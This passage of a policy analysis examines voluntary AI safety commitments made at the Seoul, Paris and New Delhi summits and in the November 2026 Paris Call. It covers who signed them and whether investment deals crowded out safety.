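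Governments did not fill the gap. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to define "red lines" in Paris, meaning levels of risk that would require an international response. Paris "went the other way", and Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said Britain refused to sign the declaration partly because the declaration did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security.

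### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026, directly after a speech by Macron. He introduced them as two commitments but read out four, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The third and fourth repeated parts of the second, so there are only two distinct commitments.

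The first commitment is to share data on how people use AI. Companies will publish statistics from anonymized and aggregated usage data, either directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*). This is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. For example, a company might report what share of its chatbot's use in India is for programming and how quickly that share is growing.

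This should be useful to governments, which otherwise know little about what people do with chatbots. It is also fairly easy for some of the signers, such as Anthropic, which had been publishing data of this kind in its Economic Index since February 2025. The commitment lets each company decide which figures to release, so a company could omit any that suggest its products are replacing workers.

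The second commitment is to test AI systems in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies and governments will work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise, but participants keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. Sarvam's test of its own models in 22 Indian languages is the sort of work the commitment calls for. It also shows the problem with this flexibility, because Sarvam chose both the prompts and the criteria.

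Testing models in more languages can make them safer as well as more useful, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language that was rare in its training data. But in its description, the Indian government emphasizes how well the systems perform for "diverse populations" and doesn't ask companies to check whether safeguards work in languages such as Santali or Odia.

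*The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that companies are to publish their usage data by the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. The consultancy expects them to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a questionnaire about how organizations manage AI risks. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organization's name, but participation is voluntary.

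### Who signed in New Delhi?

The Asia Group names eleven signers:

- **International companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Indian developers:** BharatGen, Gnani.AI, Sarvam and Soket.

Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* omits Amazon and Cohere from its list. There may have been a twelfth signer. Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage by their first names, and eight of them appear to have come from international companies, one more than The Asia Group lists. The Asia Group names Anthropic twice, so it may have left out another company by mistake.

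Mistral is on neither list, although its chief executive, Mensch, was in New Delhi. Nolan reports that Mensch argued in his speech that every organization running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He meant that customers should not depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off, which concerns sovereignty more than dangerous models.

All seven international companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, and METR lists a safety framework for each of them. The New Delhi commitments added to those earlier promises, which still applied. The four Indian developers had not signed in Seoul, so they have made no summit commitments on severe risks. This would matter more if Sarvam builds its planned trillion-parameter model, but for now the four developers' models remain well behind the best ones.

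### How New Delhi differed from Seoul

The Seoul commitments address whether a company should release a model at all, while the New Delhi commitments cover who uses a model after its release, what they use it for, and how well it works in their language.

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent and gives poor medical advice in Odia. Under the Seoul commitments, the first fault could oblige the company to cancel the release. The New Delhi commitments cover only the second, and the company would meet them by running the test that revealed it. They don't require the company to fix the fault or delay the model.

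Perrigo (2026) points out in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the New Delhi text also made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on AI risks. In his speech, however, Altman said the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence and warned of a global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in his that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in every area, could arrive within five years. The commitments that both companies signed did not address either prospect.

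Opinions of the result varied. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but were left out of the official outcome. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing start-up Humane Intelligence, approved of the Indian hosts' emphasis on welfare and happiness and told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have chosen such a slogan.

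The hosts could not easily ask for more. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and five of the seven international signers besides Anthropic and Cohere are large American companies that need good relations with the US government. Governments did agree to a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices for secure and reliable systems. It could help developers that lack their own safety teams, but it places no limits on companies.

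### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron returned to frontier risks on 9 November 2026, when he hosted a meeting at the Élysée on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork.

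The full text appears in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers of frontier models commit to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build mechanisms to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use;
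- work on a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight.

Developers, governments and researchers also promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. The text mentions misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems.

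In some ways these commitments go further than those made at Seoul. The shutdown promise covers models that a company uses only internally, and the signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. The compliance promise could be demanding in a country with strict standards, but it adds no requirements where no standards exist.

The Paris Call is weaker in other ways. It has no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it sets no shared risk limits, and it does not repeat the Seoul requirement that each company set its own. A company must be able to shut a model down, but the text does not specify when it would have to. The clause on outside testing contains a second qualification, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which would let a company carry on much as before. The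 French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force.

The shutdown promise also means less for Mistral than for OpenAI, because it covers only models within a developer's control. Mistral can stop its own servers, but copies of Large 4 would keep running elsewhere. The text mentions a related risk, "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers agree that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they don't promise any specific action.

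### Who signed the Paris Call?

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. It is probably the more recent list. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remained open and the list was changing. The Dutch text also includes a small addition that appears in the version on the Élysée's site.

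Mistral is on both lists. Neither list includes an Indian company or the Indian government. Google, Meta and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc, and neither did the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The absence of Google and Meta is a large gap, since both had signed in Seoul and New Delhi.

By signing the Paris Call, Mistral made a new public promise on severe risks, two and a half years after its first. This doesn't make up for its missing framework, because companies that sign the Call aren't asked to publish one.

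### The promises compared

| Promises | Subject | Deadline | Public evidence | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks: thresholds, safeguards, halting a model | Paris summit, February 2025 | Twelve published frameworks by December 2025 | None |
| Company initiatives in Paris, February 2025 | Child abuse material, environment, public-interest AI | No common deadline | Software, grants and projects | None |
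| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Usage data and language testing | Geneva summit, June 2027, for usage data | Published statistics and test results | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | None | Test results in a shared format, once one exists | None |

Companies face no penalty for breaking any of these promises, so the main pressure to keep them comes from outsiders who can see when a company breaks one. Breaches are easiest to spot with the Seoul commitments, which called for a specific document by a specific date.

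By the Geneva summit, anyone will be able to see which signers have published figures under the New Delhi promise on usage data, though a single page of statistics might be enough to qualify. The language promise has no clear end point, and a company could satisfy it with a test in one additional language.

The Paris Call covers the most serious risks, and compliance with it is the hardest to check. A company that declines an outside evaluation can say that one was not appropriate, and the text names no one to judge that claim.

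## Did investment deals displace safety?

Investment got more attention than safety at both summits. But most of the money came from investors that had made no safety promises in Seoul, and it is doubtful that companies would have promised more if the hosts had left the deals out. People who say that deals displaced safety may mean any of three things:

- Prominence: investment took up more room than safety in the hosts' speeches, the closing declarations and the press.
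- Substitution: companies that had brought safety promises to Seoul brought money to Paris and New Delhi instead.
- Causation: companies or governments would have agreed more on safety if there had been no deals.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a president can spend a whole speech on data centers without any company dropping a safety promise.

### How much room did safety get?

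Macron's speech at the end of the first day in Paris is the best evidence that investment deals were prominent. He mentioned the €109 billion three times, praised France's nuclear electricity and said that choosing Europe and France for AI was "exactly what this summit is about". He promised to protect children and copyright but did not use the words "safety" or "risk". He was partly addressing investors and entrepreneurs, and he left regulation for the heads of state to discuss the next day.

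Neither summit's closing declaration contains an investment total. The Paris text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and takes note of the voluntary commitments. This is little on safety, given that the companies' safety frameworks were due by that week, but the text omits the €109 billion entirely. The New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "investment". A short passage covers security and "industry-led voluntary measures", and most of the rest concerns access, skills, science and energy. Safety therefore lost ground to development, rather than to investment, in the official texts between Paris and New Delhi.

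In March 2025, Clara Chappaz, then France's AI minister, described the results of the Paris summit to members of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). She began with the declaration, Current AI and the sustainability coalition, and mentioned the €109 billion in investment only when she turned to national strategy. Her opening statement left out the safety frameworks. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the session, had opened it with Stargate, DeepSeek and the investment totals before turning to global governance.

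The headline of India's closing press release, Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), is about the world's endorsement of the country's "Responsible AI Vision" and does not mention money. Deccan Chronicle's headline, *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit*, is about the investment pledges, though in the same article Vaishnaw promised that safety would be one focus of India's next AI mission.

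Other journalists also emphasized business. Silicon Republic's *Key takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (2025) listed "action", "investments" and "opportunities", and Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* called the New Delhi event an "all-purpose trade show". By contrast, *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British industry association techUK, put Bengio's International AI Safety Report first among four outcomes.

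Much of the safety discussion took place away from the main stage. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that organizations presented company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris and that the organizers relegated discussion of Bengio's report to a back room. Trustworthy AI was one of the summit's five official themes and investment was not, so RUSI goes too far in concluding that the hosts had "excised" the discussion of risk. An academic writing for the University of York (*AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*) also took part in a panel on governance and industry commitments inside the Grand Palais, the main venue.

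The New Delhi summit was similar. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* that the event for Bengio's report was held at the Canadian Embassy, where Bengio spoke by video because he was stuck in traffic. But the main venue also had sessions on safety. *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes one on open-source tools for safe and trustworthy AI, whose co-hosts included Britain's AI Security Institute and Mistral.

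The most systematic evidence comes from Apar Gupta, a lawyer who directs the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. Just before the Delhi summit, he analyzed its program of 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). Government bodies helped organize 317 of the events (about 40 percent), and companies and industry associations ran another 278 (35 percent), leaving fewer than 200 for everyone else. Words such as "growth", "scale" and "infrastructure" were common in the agenda. The count does not measure how much of the program was about deals, since a company can organize a session on testing. The words Gupta found missing, such as "surveillance" and "caste", also concern human rights more than dangerous models.

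### Did companies bring money instead of promises?

Little of the money came from companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Mistral were the only signers on the French list. Amazon's €6 billion was about 6 percent of the total, and Mistral's entry gave no amount. In India, Google's $15 billion was about 6 percent of the $239.8 billion in the government's statement. Adding Microsoft's and Amazon's Indian plans raises the signers' share to 23 percent, but all three companies' plans predated the summit.

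Brookfield, Fluidstack, Reliance and Adani had made no promises at Seoul that their investments could displace. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so a promise from them about when to withhold a model would have meant little.

The UAE is a more complicated case because two Emirati developers, the technology group G42 and the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute, a research center, signed in Seoul. G42 was also a founding partner of MGX, the fund behind the campus at Fouju. Attributing the whole campus to G42 would raise the signers' share of the French total from 6 to 51 percent. But G42 also published a safety framework, so it did not substitute investment for one. The Technology Innovation Institute had no framework in METR's December 2025 survey, but it was not among the investors on the French list.

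Amazon and Mistral are a more direct test because both had made safety promises in Seoul and were on the French investment list. Amazon published its safety framework the same month as the Paris summit, while Macron was presenting Amazon's investment plan. Mistral fits the claim that investment displaced safety much better. It came to Paris with a chatbot app and plans for a data center, but apparently no safety framework. But nothing indicates that the data center was the reason. Mistral was a small company and had fewer staff to spare than Amazon to write one.

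For the Paris summit, OpenAI added a sales pitch to its safety work without abandoning that work. Three days beforehand, it published a post that began with economic growth and French customers such as the drugmaker Sanofi (OpenAI, 2025). The second half reported on its safety promises. Since the Seoul summit, the company had released system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results, for five models. The American and British safety institutes had evaluated two of its models, o1-preview and o1.

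The companies did change the emphasis of their public statements. In Paris, Pichai said "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). A month later, Axios (2025) reported that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about growth and beating China. The change was not permanent, though. In New Delhi, Altman said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, according to Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026).

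The claim that investment deals displaced safety fits the host governments better than the companies. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings in Paris were more interested in getting huge data centers built than in safety. OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it wanted governments to support such projects, but Macron's speech supports its account. The British and South Korean governments had asked companies for risk thresholds at the Seoul summit, whereas the French government mainly asked for investment in Paris.

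### Would safety have done better without the deals?

Whether investment deals displaced safety depends on what would have happened at the same summits without the investment announcements. No one can observe that, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The British press release on the Seoul commitments calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" |
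| July 2024 | Macron's envoy for the summit calls for action beyond "commitments" |
| 20–21 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump announces Stargate |
| 6–9 February 2025 | France announces the Emirati deal and then the €109 billion total |
| 11 February 2025 | US Vice President JD Vance speaks in Paris |
| Days later | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| February 2026 | The United States endorses the New Delhi declaration |

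The French government had broadened the agenda long before it announced any of the deals. When Haddad (2024) interviewed Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, for *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action*, she was already calling the event the AI Action Summit and asking for more than commitments. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that on 5 February 2025 a member of parliament suggested that one panel title echoed Trump's new "efficiency" department. Bouverot replied that the organizers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier.

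In the same hearing, Bouverot said the summit had a "clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The decision to broaden the agenda came before the deals, so they could not have caused it, but the hope of attracting them may have contributed. If so, the broad agenda and the investment announcements both came from French economic policy. Without the announcements, the summit would still not have returned to the Seoul agenda. India's case looks similar. Gupta notes that Modi announced the New Delhi summit's goals in Paris, a year before Reliance and Adani made their pledges.

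DeepSeek and Stargate probably explain why France publicized an investment total so prominently. At the hearing on 5 February, members from the left and the right asked about DeepSeek, and one asked whether France could hope to attract investment on the scale of Stargate. But the broader agenda was in place by then.

The American turn against regulation was probably the largest obstacle to a stronger agreement between governments. In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Nover (2025) reports in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that Vance told the audience he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports his warning that excessive regulation could cripple the industry. In *Vice President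 JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's cautious approach.

Most leading frontier developers are American, so other governments could achieve little against Washington's wishes. The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a change that Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls noteworthy. The New Delhi text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, was easier for the Trump administration to accept.

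Still, Vance spoke on the last day in Paris, when the program was almost over. His speech also does not explain why companies made no new promises there on dangerous models. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so his objection to regulation did not apply to them, and several American signers published their frameworks in the same month as the Paris summit.

Britain moved away from the word "safety" without hosting either of the later summits. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* treats the British institute's new name as part of a wider policy change. Britain also wanted investment. Peter Kyle, its technology secretary, promoted data center sites during the week in Paris, but according to the University of York account, he also stressed safety and assurance in the same talk.

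Some safety work had also moved to permanent bodies. The British and American institutes were testing models, the OECD was collecting companies' reports on risk management, and France was setting up an institute. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) calls the French institute the first of its kind in Europe, although Britain already had one. Specialists can probably test models better in a laboratory than at a summit. But the Paris summit was supposed to give companies a public deadline, and an institute cannot set the same kind of deadline as a meeting of world leaders.

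The deals could plausibly have weakened safety directly, because a government courting investors may avoid demands that could annoy them. Macron told investors in Paris that he had heard their complaints about slow procedures and would simplify the rules. However, he was mostly talking about permits and approvals, and the largest investors had no frontier models to test. Brookfield, for example, had little reason to object if France asked OpenAI or Mistral for a safety framework.

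### Separate meetings for deals and safety

Britain held separate meetings on AI safety and investment in 2023. The Bletchley summit ended on 2 November, and on 27 November the government hosted a Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court Palace, where it announced £29.5 billion of investment. The hundred guests at Bletchley could therefore concentrate on safety, and the government obtained its testing arrangement with the companies.

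The comparison shows that a government can pursue both aims within a month without combining them. It is weaker evidence that separating them produced the safety agreement, because Britain also had a cooperative US administration, a much smaller meeting and no Stargate to compete with. And the separate venue did not make companies keep their word, since most were reportedly slow to open their models to the British institute.

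France could have done the same, because it already had the Choose France fair. The next one was only three months after the Paris summit, and Macron could have saved the €109 billion in pledges for it. Companies would probably have made most of the same pledges there, since they also made pledges at the fairs before and after. France would mainly have lost a quick response to Stargate. It therefore chose to put the deals in the AI summit, and that made safety less prominent.

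Waiting until May might not have produced stronger promises. Bouverot thought companies already had plenty of commitments, and the French organizers planned to streamline them.

Macron later took an approach closer to Britain's. In November 2026, five months after that year's Choose France fair, he held the separate meeting that produced the Paris Call. This suggests that a president can court investors and still ask AI companies for promises about severe risks. The smaller setting may have helped, or the companies may just have been more willing by then.

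### What the critics argue

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". His is the best-known criticism of the summit, but he did not blame the investment deals. He thanked the French government and named three subjects that deserved more attention: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced models, and disruption of the labor market. He thought AI could match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He welcomed the companies' safety plans and asked governments to enforce transparency about them.

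The best reply to Amodei is that the summit could not have delivered the enforcement he wanted most, because enforcement requires law and Washington was repealing its own rules. His first subject was also winning a technological competition, which is close to the reason Macron gave for the investments. The reply is weaker on his second subject. Governments could have discussed how to measure the risks of cyberattacks or biological weapons without passing a law, and Amodei was asking for that too.

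The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration because it was too vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Most governments signed anyway. Refusing to sign a weak text can pressure the host to write a better one, but the two best-known refusals, by Britain and the United States, did not lead to anything stronger. Britain partly shared the institute's complaint, while the United States opposed the kind of rules the institute wanted. A larger boycott might have meant losing the few lines on safety that the text did contain.

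Critics of the New Delhi summit more often complain that it had become a trade fair. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* argues that the hosts promised welfare for all and delivered a wave of investment announcements. In Tech Policy Press, Gupta objects that chief executives had their own roundtable and a place alongside national leaders, while workers and human rights groups had no equivalent. He expected companies to negotiate in private over rules that would affect everyone else.

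Defenders of the New Delhi summit can answer that Bletchley was far more exclusive. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) reports that Bletchley's hundred guests included AI companies that negotiated directly with governments, whereas New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants. The Press Information Bureau insisted that the New Delhi summit was "not a trade fair alone", which implies that it was partly one. The sessions on testing showed that a trade fair can include serious meetings.

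Alexandra Reeves Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, attended the events at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. In Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026), she said that the Indian organizers had included more voices but that "voices alone aren't enough". In her view, each summit paid less attention to concrete results and failed to build on the one before. The missing safety frameworks support her criticism. Without dropping any deals, the Paris organizers could have checked which companies had met the Seoul deadline. The New Delhi commitment on usage data partly answers her criticism because it gives the Geneva summit something to check, although it is an easier promise to keep.

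### What the defenders argue

Bouverot argued that the summits needed to become more concrete. She told members of parliament that people who understood and tried AI would see it as a practical tool with benefits and drawbacks, not as science fiction. French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* quotes her as saying that governments must do everything they can to mitigate the risks and encourage good outcomes. She also wanted French companies and public bodies to use French models, because otherwise France could become just a customer for foreign ones.

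Bouverot's case for a broader agenda is reasonable, because job losses and energy use matter even if no model ever escapes human control. It is less convincing as a reason to spend so little time on severe risks. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that banners in the Grand Palais read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Yet nearly 100 experts had just published a scientific report that covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control. If she wanted action beyond commitments, the obvious step was to check whether companies had kept their existing ones.

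Indian officials put access first. TIME describes posters across Delhi saying that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". The New Delhi declaration likewise puts affordable computing and internet access ahead of security. Singh et al. defend these priorities in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays on the summit. They argue that spreading AI's benefits is a legitimate basis for international cooperation and should not wait until governments settle the questions about safety. For a farmer who cannot use an English-language chatbot, the lack of a good model in Odia or Santali is a more immediate problem than a future model that helps build a weapon.

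This is a strong argument against a summit devoted only to frontier risks. But poorer countries also need safe models, and because few of them can test the systems they import, they have much to gain from tests before release. The argument also justifies the declaration better than it justifies the $250 billion, since India's subsidized chips and language models do much more for access than data centers leased to foreign companies.

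Chris Lehane of OpenAI combined the economic argument with the one about access. In Paris, he said AI raises productivity and has a "nation-building capacity", according to MLex. His colleagues contrasted OpenAI's "democratic AI" with the "autocratic AI" that governments might otherwise use. A year later, NDTV's *OpenAI's Chris Lehane Calls For Right To AI For Responsible Innovation* reported his view that AI resembles electricity and that governments should make it accessible and secure. By this argument, investment is part of getting AI right, because people who cannot use it will fall behind.

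Lehane has an interest in this argument because his employer sells what he wants governments to spread. He may still be right, since wide access could stop a few companies or countries from gaining too much power. Altman likewise warned in New Delhi that centralization "could lead to ruin". But wider access also means more people could misuse a capable model, which is why OpenAI tests whether its models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Electricity is also widely available, but companies have to meet safety standards before they connect a house.
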